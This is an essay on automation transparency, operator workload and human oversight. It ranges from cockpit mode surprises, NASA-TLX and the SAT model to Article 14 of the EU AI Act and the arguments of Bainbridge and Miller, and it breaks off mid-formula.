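# Automation Transparency and Operator Workload: Relieving People of Work While Asking Them to Judge It

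## Automation, operators and workload

*Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as the independent performance, by a device or system, of a function that a person used to carry out. The definition fits an autopilot, a hospital's dosing pump and a program that writes code. The operator is the person who remains responsible for the task, such as a pilot, a ship's navigator, a clinician or a programmer. Organisations often automate a task because operators cannot give it the attention, skill or exactness it needs, but designers and regulators then often want the same operators to understand and judge what the machine is doing. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have repeatedly examined how well those two aims go together since the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of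 Automation" in 1983.

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop cockpit simulation at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory in which 24 Army aviators handled four tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target. When one of four lights came on, they had five seconds to press the matching button. The radio carried messages for several call signs, and they had to listen for one call sign and retune as instructed. They also had to keep two steadily draining fuel tanks near 2,000 units by switching pumps, some of which failed. In some sessions, when the software estimated that workload had passed a threshold, the switch for one task turned red, and the aviator could flip it to hand that task to the computer. If the computer took over the joystick, for example, it corrected the circle's drift, which left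 the aviator with a free hand and more time to watch the fuel.

### Three limits that automation relieves

The aviator in that exercise can do each of the four jobs alone but doesn't have enough attention to do them all at once. This is an old reason for automating aircraft. Vogl and colleagues cite a 1956 warning that takeoff, landing and combat could demand more than a pilot could give. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies review of research on people working with AI, says more generally that automation often exists so that people can do other tasks.

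People also use automation for tasks they lack the skill to do. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, list automated translators among the technologies meant to reduce or regulate mental work, and a translator can reduce the work of a bilingual clerk with many letters to translate. But a doctor who knows no Polish may use one to read a patient's records from Warsaw because she could not translate them herself, even with plenty of time.

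Another reason to automate is precision, which here includes speed and the number of variables a machine can weigh. Some US Air Force fighters carry an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over the flight controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The pilot knows how to pull up, but the computer can calculate the last safe moment to do so and act without a person's delay. The National Academies report that the system has been credited with saving several lives. A program that ranks hospital patients by risk helps with the same limit in a slower setting, because it combines dozens of readings, which no clinician can do consistently by eye.

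We can separate these reasons for automating by supposing that the operator has no other duties and as much time as the situation allows. The aviator could then do the tracking by hand. The doctor still could not read Polish, though she could learn with a few years of lessons. The fighter pilot still could not react as fast as the computer, even with more training. Many systems relieve more than one limit. An autopilot on a long flight, for example, frees the crew's attention and may also hold altitude more steadily than they would. The limit depends on the user as well as the product, since the same translator saves the clerk time and gives the doctor an ability she lacks.

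### From doing to supervising

After flipping the switch, the aviator is still responsible for the joystick task, but the work is now to decide when to hand the task over, keep some watch on how the computer is doing, notice mistakes and decide when to take the task back. Vogl and colleagues built mistakes into the Army simulation. They set the automation to score about 85 percent on tracking and 80 percent on the other jobs, roughly the standard of a novice or slightly better. The simulation plays static when the computer tunes the wrong radio channel.

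Researchers call this kind of work supervisory control. The operator sets a machine's goals, monitors it and steps in when necessary, while the machine makes the moment-to-moment corrections. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) pointed out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it. Physical effort falls, and part of the mental effort moves from acting to watching. An operator who also has direct tasks, as the aviator does, must divide attention between those tasks and the machine.

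This arrangement is common in aviation and becoming more common. A Black Hawk helicopter flew fully autonomously in 2022, and Vogl and colleagues treat that flight as a preview of the military pilot's future role. As an example of a supervisor stepping in, they cite Neil Armstrong's manual override of the automated descent during the Apollo 11 moon landing in 1969.

### What workload means

Workload is the share of a person's limited attention and processing capacity that their current work takes up. *Dual Frequency Head Maps*, a paper on measuring workload continuously, quotes an almost identical definition from Eggemeier and colleagues, but many others are in use. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of workload measurement in human-computer interaction (HCI), counts 68 definitions in the survey by Longo and colleagues. Some define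 workload by the demands of the task, some by the operator's effort and some by the resulting performance. The most cited definitions combine all three.

Workload is a burden on a particular person. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, the 1988 chapter that introduced the field's standard questionnaire, Hart and Staveland argue that it arises from the task, the circumstances and the operator's skills and perceptions together. Two navigators in the same busy strait can therefore have different workloads. According to *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* (2026), the international standard ISO 10075-1 calls the outside influences "mental stress" and their immediate effect on the individual "mental strain".

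Workload also depends on which tasks coincide. Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory holds that people have several limited pools of attention instead of one. Seeing and hearing draw on different pools, as do verbal and spatial thinking, and perceiving and responding. A driver can listen to directions more easily than read them, because reading and watching the road both require vision. Similarly, aviators in the Army simulation heard the radio but had to look at the lights, the circle and the fuel gauges. The simulation's software estimated workload on a related principle. Vogl and colleagues modelled all 192 possible combinations of subtasks and scored each for how much its demands interfered with one another. They set a lower threshold as well as an upper one, because people with too little to do grow bored and miss things. When estimated workload fell below the lower threshold,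 the software suggested that the aviator take a job back.

### How researchers measure workload

Nobody can observe workload directly, so researchers ask people about it, watch how well they perform or record what their bodies do.

The usual way of asking is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, the operator rates six things on scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well the task went. In the original procedure the operator also goes through all 15 possible pairs of these scales and picks the member of each pair that matters more. Each pick is worth one point of weight, and the overall score is a weighted average:

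overall workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Here r is a rating and w is its weight, from 0 to 5. An operator who picks mental demand in all five of its pairs gives it a third of the total weight, and a scale the operator never picks doesn't count toward the score. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings. Hart (2006) surveyed 550 studies in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* and found 29 that compared this simpler version with the original. Some found it more sensitive, some less sensitive, and some about the same.

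The questionnaire is easy to administer and very widely used. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) reports that 522 papers used it between 2006 and 2024 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Giving six ratings during a task would interrupt the work, so researchers normally collect them afterwards and rely on memory. Hart and Staveland warn that each moment's experience gives way to the next and that people can only rate what they remember. A single score for ten minutes' work also hides a short, severe peak in a moderate average. Ratings shift with whatever the person did just before, and there is no true value to check them against.

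NASA-TLX scores also need careful interpretation. Babaei and colleagues describe two groups of participants who did nothing except wait and still averaged 12.0 and 14.8. They also cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve, so a score of 80 does not indicate a third more workload than a score of 60. The criticism in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* (Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey, 2023) concerns the level of measurement, that is, what sort of quantity the scores are. The scale also has no agreed "redline", a score that would mark workload as too high across different tasks. Hart thought in 2006 that researchers were still a long way from finding one. The NASA-TLX is better suited to comparing two versions of one task, with the same people, than to judging whether a job is safe.

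Researchers can capture peaks in workload by asking operators to rate it during the task. Vogl and colleagues prompted aviators every 30 seconds for one rating from 1 to 10. This tracks workload as it rises and falls, but each prompt adds a small task.

Performance gives a second kind of evidence. Errors on the main task may show that someone is overloaded, but people often respond to a harder task by trying harder, which keeps their results steady while the strain on them grows. A secondary task is meant to reveal that strain. The experimenter adds a minor task, such as answering a radio signal, and tells the operator to put the main task first. Slow or missed answers suggest that the main task leaves little spare capacity. However, the added task takes up capacity itself and may disturb the work under study. If multiple resource theory is right, it also mainly reveals spare capacity of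 the kind it uses, so a listening task could miss visual overload.

Researchers can record physiological signs of workload throughout a task because the operator doesn't have to answer any questions. The Army aviators wore a chest strap that recorded their heartbeat, and a camera under the screen tracked their gaze and the size of their pupils, which widen with mental effort. Pupils also respond to light, and the screen layouts to be compared differed in brightness, so Vogl and colleagues took resting measurements with each layout. Even with such precautions, the signals are noisy and vary between people and settings.

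One remedy, which Longo and colleagues recommend, is to use several measures together, but the measures often disagree. According to Babaei and colleagues, measures that each respond sensibly to changes in a task still fail to rise and fall together, which has led some researchers to doubt that they measure one underlying thing. A claim that a display "raised workload" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measure rose.

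### Situation awareness

An operator also needs situation awareness, which the human factors researcher Mica Endsley divides into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what comes next. For example, a navigator sees an echo on the radar (perception), recognises it as a ferry on a crossing course (comprehension) and expects it to pass uncomfortably close in ten minutes (projection). An operator can manage one level and fail at the next, for instance by seeing the echo but never working out where it is heading.

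In Endsley's test for this, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, experimenters freeze a simulation without warning, hide the screen and ask the operator questions. In the Army study, the aviators had to say which lights were on, which jobs the computer had done during the last round and how many seconds remained before the next workload prompt. The experimenters then scored the answers against the actual state of the simulation. The freeze interrupts the work, which limits the technique to simulators and laboratories. Researchers can instead ask people afterwards to rate their own awareness, but someone who missed an important event may well not know it.

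Situation awareness and workload have no fixed relation. Hart found that they were positively correlated in some studies, negatively correlated in others and uncorrelated in the rest. Researchers interested in both therefore have to measure each one.

### Degree of automation

The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does without the person. Parasuraman and colleagues divide a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function separately and to any extent. On a ship's bridge, a radar that only plots nearby vessels automates the gathering of information. If it also calculates how close each vessel will come, it automates analysis too. A system that recommends a change of course automates part of the choice of action, and one that steers the new course itself automates all four functions.

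The research organisation MITRE describes a series of levels used in aviation for automating choices and actions. With no automation, the person decides and acts. With decision support, the system makes suggestions, but the person still decides and acts. At the next level, the system decides and acts once the person agrees, and at the one above, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it. Under full automation, the person does nothing.

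Some critics find such scales unscientific, or object that they treat people and machines as interchangeable. According to the National Academies, defenders reply that the scales give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let researchers study how a higher degree of automation affects the people in charge.

The degree of automation can change during the work. In adaptable automation the operator changes it, and in adaptive automation the system does. The Army simulation had a version of each. In half of the sessions, the software only suggested a handover and the aviator decided. In the other half, the software took jobs and gave them back without any input from the aviator.

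## What transparency and oversight requirements ask of the operator

Software that can change its own degree of automation gives the operator one more thing to track. Airline pilots met this problem in the 1980s, when computer screens replaced many cockpit dials and a flight management system took over much of the flying. Pilots enter a route, speeds and altitudes, and the system follows them using a set of modes, each with its own rules for controlling the aircraft. It can also switch modes without a command, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude. The researcher Earl Wiener said that the three most common questions in these cockpits were what the automation was doing, why it was doing it and what it would do next. Researchers now use "transparency" to mean roughly the information that answers those questions.

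### Surprises in the cockpit

Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft. About 55 percent agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20 percent agreed that it had modes or features they didn't understand. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked Boeing 737-300 pilots to describe such surprises in detail. Only 135 of the 887 pilots who were sent the survey answered, so the replies are better evidence of what kinds of trouble occur than of how often they occur. In 25 reports, pilots could not picture the descent path that the computer had calculated. Another 28 reports described mode changes that nobody had commanded.

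In one reported case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where the screen showed the descent beginning, it did not descend. By the time the pilots understood why, its speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. They started the descent, and the system put the aircraft into a dive at 6,000 feet per minute to return it to the planned path.

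Sarter and Woods then put 20 pilots through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 on airline routes and six were finishing their training on it. Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen pilots left out that step. Four included it straight away, but one of them thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what it prevented. Near the end of the flight, the experimenters cut the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice that the guidance symbols had disappeared from a display they were looking at.

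Sarter and Woods blame weak feedback and gaps in the pilots' knowledge of the system. The necessary data may all have been in the cockpit, but the pilot had to find it on several displays, combine it and work out what it implied, often during a busy climb or descent. Weak feedback also keeps the gaps in knowledge hidden, and one pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The studies did not compare the existing displays with better ones, so we can't tell from them how much a new display would have helped compared with better training.

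Such surprises have contributed to fatal accidents. In 1990, an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected one. This would normally have changed only the target, but so close to the earlier altitude it also switched the aircraft to a mode that put the engines at idle and ignored the altitude limits programmed for the approach. The crew did not realise what had happened until ten seconds before impact. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, counts four airline accidents that involved mode problems and gives three causes: mistaking which mode is active, not understanding what it is doing and not being able to predict what it will do. These causes correspond closely to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

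In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, NASA's Charles Billings (1991) based his design principles on the premise that pilots are responsible for the flight and so must be in command. To command, they must be involved in the operation, which requires a continuing flow of information about it. They must also be able to monitor the automation, which is possible only if it normally behaves predictably. Finally, pilots need to know what the automation is set to do, and the automation needs information about what the pilots intend. On this view, an operator who is answerable for a machine's work is entitled to information about it.

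Billings also saw a drawback in the extra systems and data that pilots have to follow. He cited observations that automation may lower workload in cruise, when it is already low, and raise it during climbs and descents, when it is high. He left open whether this is inherent in automation or results from interfaces that could be simpler.

### Norman's argument for feedback

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that the fault in such accidents lay in automation that worked silently, and that people were wrong to blame too much automation.

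His main example is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The loss should have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot corrected for it by increasing amounts until it reached its limit. The aircraft then rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. They had had no time to find out what was wrong.

Norman asks us to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead. To the captain, the flying would have been just as automatic. But a first officer who had to push harder and harder against a turn would probably have said so, and the captain could have looked for the cause while the aircraft was still flying normally. The captain gives up the same work in both cases, so the danger in the first case comes from the lack of such a warning rather than from giving up the work.

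A fuel leak on a three-engine airliner shows how useful a remark can be. The second officer was feeding all the engines from tank 2 when he saw the level in tank 3 falling. He didn't know why, but he mentioned it, and the captain sent him to look at the wing. The captain then noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. The autopilot had been holding the aircraft level, without the crew noticing, against a fuel imbalance that reached about 2,000 pounds.

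A person who doesn't communicate can leave a colleague as badly informed as a silent machine can. Norman also describes a 1979 crash in which automation played no part, when a small airliner hit the ground on approach to an airport on Cape Cod, Massachusetts. The captain had become incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack, and the first officer hadn't realised. The captain was also president of the airline and rarely answered his colleagues' callouts, so his silence seemed normal. When captains in a United Airlines simulator study pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

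Norman explains that designers left feedback out because an autopilot can do its job without it, so a designer can finish building one without adding it. If the equipment never failed and could handle every situation, the operator wouldn't need feedback either, and there would be no need for an operator. Since equipment does fail, the people who must take over have to know what has been going on.

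Norman acknowledges a problem with this argument, which is that the crews in one sense already had the information. The autopilot moved the pilots' own control wheel, and anyone could have seen it turn. When Norman took part in an informal simulator replication of the fuel leak, the second officer missed the wheel's position even though he had read the report of the original incident. Feedback must therefore direct attention as well as be available. Alarms do that badly, because each one sounds at a fixed threshold and a cockpit full of them produces many warnings that don't matter. Constant commentary would be as irritating as a back-seat driver. A programmer could easily write a warning for one known problem, such as an autopilot that is correcting more than usual. Norman thought that covering problems in general would take a system that could recognise which changes mattered and raise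 them as tactfully as a colleague would, and in 1989 nobody knew how to build one. He concluded that automation should be either more intelligent or less, because the level it had reached was worse than either.

I think Norman's cases make it hard to defend automation that doesn't show when it is having trouble, but they are less informative about how much attention operators need to follow its reports. The first officer's remark is useful partly because it is short, well timed and about something that has changed. A display that reports everything all the time has none of those advantages. The National Academies add that transparency helps only once the operator is paying attention to the system, and they expect operators to monitor AI systems poorly when other tasks compete for attention.

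### What a transparent display contains

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model sets out what an operator should be able to learn from a display. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed it in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report. An agent here is a robot or program that plans and acts with some independence. The model adapts Endsley's three levels, which concern the whole situation, to the agent's behaviour.

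Suppose a collision-avoidance system is steering a ship on a course of 080 degrees, slightly north of east, and a ferry is approaching from the right.

Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and planned actions. The display might read, "Turning right to 110 degrees to pass behind the ferry." The navigator can see what the ship is doing, but not whether the system accounted for the shallow water to the left or turns right by default.

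Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning, including the constraints it considered. The display now also shows that the ferry would otherwise pass within 0.3 nautical miles, that the ship must give way to a vessel on its right, and that shallow water rules out a left turn. The navigator can check each of these against the radar and the chart, and may notice a mistake, such as a fishing boat the system missed.

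Level 3 adds what the agent expects to happen and how uncertain the agent is. The ship should pass 1.1 miles behind the ferry at 14:32 and be back on its route by 14:40. If the ferry turns early for the harbour, the gap shrinks to 0.6 miles. The navigator now knows what to watch for and roughly when, but she has about ten facts to read instead of one, and she must read them while the ship is turning. Later laboratory experiments compare displays that stop at different SAT levels.

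Chen and colleagues treat transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand the agent's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. The National Academies' 2022 review adds timing to the definition, using "transparency" for a real-time understanding of what an AI system is doing and "explainability" for retrospective information about the reasons for an action or recommendation. Under that distinction, the reasons for a ship's turn provide transparency if the navigator learns them during the turn, and an explanation if she reads them at the end of her watch.

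The same display can meet one definition of transparency but not the other. A display with all three SAT levels contains everything that Chen and colleagues list, but it doesn't give the navigator a real-time understanding if she can't read it before the ferry arrives. Christopher Miller objects that reading such information takes up the attention automation was meant to free. His objection applies to information given during the task, which we can call real-time transparency. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, by Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues, examined 14 empirical papers and found varied definitions and mixed results, so anyone claiming that "transparency helps" needs to specify what the operator saw and when.

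### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used in hiring, in education and in deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

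The fourth paragraph lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table below applies this list to a nurse who oversees a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The right-hand column is my reading of when she would need each ability, since the Act does not specify this.

| What the overseer must be able to do | When she needs it |
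|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations | Mostly before use, through training |
| Monitor its operation and detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance | During use |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | Training can introduce it, but it matters at each decision |
| Interpret its output correctly | Before acting on a ranking |
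| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | At or after a decision, while a change can still help |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure | During use, in time to prevent harm |

Only monitoring and intervention clearly require the nurse to follow the system while it runs, and even then she may not need to understand its reasoning. If the program ranks every patient as equally urgent, she can stop it without knowing why. But to interpret a ranking, she has to judge what it means for a particular patient. That can be easy when the patient is in front of her and the queue is short, but with thirty people waiting, it comes close to assessing every patient again.

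How much real-time understanding Article 14 requires therefore depends on the system. If a program sorts job applications overnight, a recruiter can examine its output in the morning, before anyone is rejected, but a system that acts within seconds leaves no time for this. For one kind of system, those that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

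The provider, in our example the company that makes the ranking program, must build in oversight measures where technically feasible or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. Article 13 also requires the provider to supply instructions and to make the system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output. Under Article 26, the hospital, as the "deployer", must follow those instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

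Article 14 places no separate duty on the nurse, though her employer or professional body may. The provider must make it possible for her to understand the system, which is easier to prove than that she actually understood it during a night shift. Whether she has enough time depends largely on the hospital. "Necessary support" arguably includes a manageable number of patients, but the Act doesn't specify that number or how many minutes each check should take.

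These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft and ships' equipment, which have their own EU safety laws, but lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws.

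### Can people do what oversight policies require?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Some forbid decisions made by a machine alone, while others require that officials keep their discretion or that human involvement be "meaningful". Green argues from the experimental evidence that people generally can't do what these policies require. They struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is, they follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations don't reliably fix this.

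Green also argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. A government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. He would therefore require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead. In our example, the hospital would have to test whether nurses catch wrong rankings under normal conditions before relying on them to do so.

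Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several others, including slowing a process down, treating the people affected with dignity and giving them someone who is accountable. A nurse who explains a long wait to a patient does something valuable even if she never improves a ranking. But these benefits don't justify a policy whose stated purpose is safety. Article 14 requires monitoring, detection and intervention, which depend heavily on whether she notices mistakes.

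In another reply, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) accept that oversight often fails and argue that, to be effective, overseers need the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, control over their own conduct and suitable intentions. Transparency mainly helps with access to the facts. A nurse with an excellent display but no authority to change the queue is still an ineffective overseer. I don't see much disagreement with Green here, since an agency could use the four conditions to design oversight and would still need his test to find out whether it had met them.

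More recent work makes the idea of such a test more precise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell errors from correct output (sensitivity) from their readiness to report an error (response bias). A standard measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose that 10 of 100 rankings are wrong. A nurse rejects 5 of the wrong ones and 9 of the 90 right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. After a warning about over-reliance, which means accepting wrong output, she rejects 7 of the wrong ones but also 20 of the right ones. Her d′ is still about 1.3. She has become more suspicious without getting any better at telling good rankings from bad, and has moved towards under-reliance,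 which means rejecting output that is right.

The example suggests a weakness in Article 14's requirement that overseers remain aware of over-reliance. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling this awareness, although over-reliance also depends on the system's design and the setting in which people use it. They question whether the law should regulate the risk of over-reliance directly, and propose that the technical standards written under the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

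## The argument that relief and oversight conflict

The nurse who oversees the emergency queue can get better at spotting wrong rankings only if she can check a program that the hospital installed because it ranks patients better than she does. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that organisations often ask operators to make checks that nobody could carry out. About thirty years later, Christopher Miller, who studies how people delegate work to machines, reached a similar conclusion from the operator's limited attention alone.

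### Bainbridge's "impossible task"

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works. She observed that designers who thought operators unreliable tried to remove them, but still left them the tasks nobody knew how to automate. The operators also had to watch the computer and step in when it went wrong.

Suppose a plant heats a batch of resin along a set temperature curve, so that 80 degrees is right after twenty minutes and dangerous after forty. An operator watching the controller has to know the curve. Bainbridge thought this required special training or a special display, but a plant can provide either.

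The controller's speed is harder to deal with. If engineers can fully specify how to make a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person can, using more variables and more exact criteria. The resin controller might read thirty sensors and adjust the heat, pressure and flow ten times a second. The operator can't repeat those calculations as they happen, so she can't confirm that the controller is following its rules. She can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for this process, she has little basis for that judgement either, which is why Bainbridge called this an "impossible task".

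Her reasoning has six steps:

1. An organisation gives a decision to a computer because the computer makes it better than the operator does.
2. The computer works faster and weighs more variables than she can.
3. To check in real time that it is following its rules, she would have to repeat its work at its speed.
4. She can't do that, so she can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.
5. To judge them well, she needs the same judgement that the organisation found inadequate for making the decisions.
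6. She therefore has no sound way to tell which decisions to accept.

The argument rests on two of the three limits that automation relieves, precision and skill. The operator's precision is limited because she can't match the computer's speed or weigh as many variables, and her skill is limited because her judgement is inadequate for the process. The argument doesn't depend on the third limit, attention, so it would apply equally to an operator who had nothing else to do.

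*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) restates this irony but adds that the organisation may install the machine because it does the job more cheaply, rather than more reliably. Bainbridge's reasoning doesn't apply to a machine that is only cheaper. If a company replaces a bilingual clerk with a translation program to save money, the clerk can still check its work, because she knows what a good translation looks like.

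The argument is also weaker if the computer is better only on average. A program may rank patients more accurately overall than a nurse does and still be wrong about a man who has turned grey since someone last took his blood pressure. The nurse can see him, so she has a good reason to overrule the program. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that designers work from an imagined version of a job, which always differs from the real one, and that people make systems work by adapting to the difference. An operator can therefore have grounds for rejecting a decision even when the computer has followed its rules. But she must recognise when her information is better than the program's, and she can't do that reliably just by knowing that such cases exist.

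### A machine slow enough to follow

Bainbridge wrote that if the operator must monitor the details of the computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria the operator can follow, and work at a rate the operator can follow, even if another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision can't trace back through the steps to find where the disagreement begins.

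One collision-avoidance system for ships might compare thousands of combinations of course and speed and pick the one with the lowest calculated risk. Another might find the nearest vessel on a collision course, apply the right-of-way rule and try turns of 10, 20 and 30 degrees until one is safe. A navigator can follow the second system because she would reason in much the same way, but with it the ship may sometimes take a longer route or miss a better manoeuvre.

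The size of this sacrifice depends on why the ship has the system. If the navigator could plan the turn herself but is busy with the radio, a system that plans the way she does still relieves her, and little is lost. If the strait is too crowded for anyone to plan a safe turn in time, slowing the system down removes the reason for having it. The ground collision avoidance system on a fighter is an extreme case, because the aircraft would hit the ground before the pilot could follow the calculation.

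For failures that develop within a few seconds, as they can in some nuclear reactors, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response instead of a human check, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide that response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

### Ephrath's evidence on workload

Bainbridge discusses the workload of checking in one sentence, which describes a study by the engineer Arye Ephrath. In the study, a system performed worse when a computer helped its operator, because he still made the decisions and checking the computer added to his workload. The computer would have saved him effort only if he had stopped making those decisions.

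The result is plausible but thinly documented. Bainbridge cites a talk that Ephrath gave at a NATO symposium in Denmark in 1980. She doesn't describe the task, the number of participants or the size of the effect, so the study shows one way help can add work but not how common this is.

Ephrath also published an opposite result. In *Detection by Pilots of System Failures during Instrument Landings*, Ephrath and Curry (1977) studied pilots in simulated landings in poor visibility. Workload was lowest when the pilots only monitored an automatic approach and highest when they took an active part in the control. The pilots also noticed failures faster in an axis (one direction of control, such as up and down) that the automation handled than in one they controlled by hand.

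A third study, Ephrath and Young's *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures* (1981), compared active control with monitoring. According to Bainbridge, people performed better by hand when they had a single thing to control, and better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She took this to mean that automated help is most useful when workload is high.

These findings are compatible if the amount of work in checking depends on how the operator does it. A pilot who monitors an automatic approach can compare a few instruments with the values they should show, without working out each correction. The operator in the 1980 study made each decision himself and also had to deal with the computer's answer. An operator's choice between these methods may depend on trust as much as on the display. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that people let a computer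 assign most of the work when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. If that is typical, operators may refuse relief when they most need it.

### Miller's argument about attention

Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, makes a general argument from the effort that checking takes. He holds that the usual idea of transparency doesn't make sense because, in most circumstances, people can't be aware of everything the automation is doing, and why, "if there is to be any cognitive workload savings".

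This argument can also be written as numbered steps, including one premise that it needs but that is easy to overlook:

1. An organisation automates a task because the operator doesn't have enough attention for it alongside her other duties.
2. She needs attention to read and understand what the machine is doing and why.
3. This attention comes from the same limited supply as the attention for her other duties.
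4. Taking in everything the machine does, with its reasons, needs at least as much attention as the automation frees.
5. An operator who takes in everything therefore saves no workload, and one who does save workload remains unaware of something.

This argument rests only on the attention limit, so it applies even to an expert who could do the task perfectly and would spot any mistake she looked at. A quiet night would solve Miller's problem for her, but it wouldn't help the doctor who can't read Polish judge a translation. The two problems therefore need different remedies, and a display that saves the busy expert a minute may not help the doctor.

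Miller's conclusion also applies only to awareness of everything, so an operator can still learn something useful about the machine and save work overall. He doesn't reject transparency, and proposes that the way an operator delegates a task should determine what the machine reports back.

The argument assumes that all this attention comes from one supply, but it may not. If multiple resource theory is right, a short spoken report may take little attention from a navigator who is busy looking at a radar screen, though it would compete with the radio. But the argument depends mostly on the premise that taking in all the results and reasons takes as much attention as doing the task. A navigator who reads that a ferry will pass 1.1 miles away hasn't had to calculate the distance, and reading a result usually takes less effort than producing it. Whether the total effort is as great has to be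 measured, and it will vary from one task to another.

### An illustration in minutes

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the same automation can either relieve an operator or overload her. An operator handles 12 items an hour, such as insurance claims, and each takes 4 minutes by hand. She also has 20 minutes of other duties every hour. A machine then takes over the items, and she spends one minute checking each.

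| Arrangement | Items per hour | Minutes per item | Other duties | Total minutes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 12 | 4 | 20 | 68 |
| Checking the machine's work | 12 | 1 | 20 | 32 |
| Checking at a higher volume | 60 | 1 | 20 | 80 |

By hand, she has 68 minutes of work each hour and falls behind. With the machine, she needs 32 minutes while checking every item, so relief and full oversight are compatible at this volume. If the company then uses the machine's speed to process 60 items an hour, she needs 80 minutes and is worse off than before the automation.

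Checking hasn't become any harder in the last case. Checking 60 items still takes a quarter of the 240 minutes needed to do them by hand. She is overloaded because the company has used the time she saved, and more, to increase output. At one minute per check, she can handle up to 40 items an hour. Beyond that, she has to skip or rush some checks, or neglect her other duties.

Minutes are only a rough measure of workload. An operator with 32 minutes of work in an hour can still be overloaded if ten items arrive at once.

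### The break-even condition

Some of the machine's items will be wrong, and the operator has to put them right. Automation with full checking saves her time on an average item only if

C + pR < D

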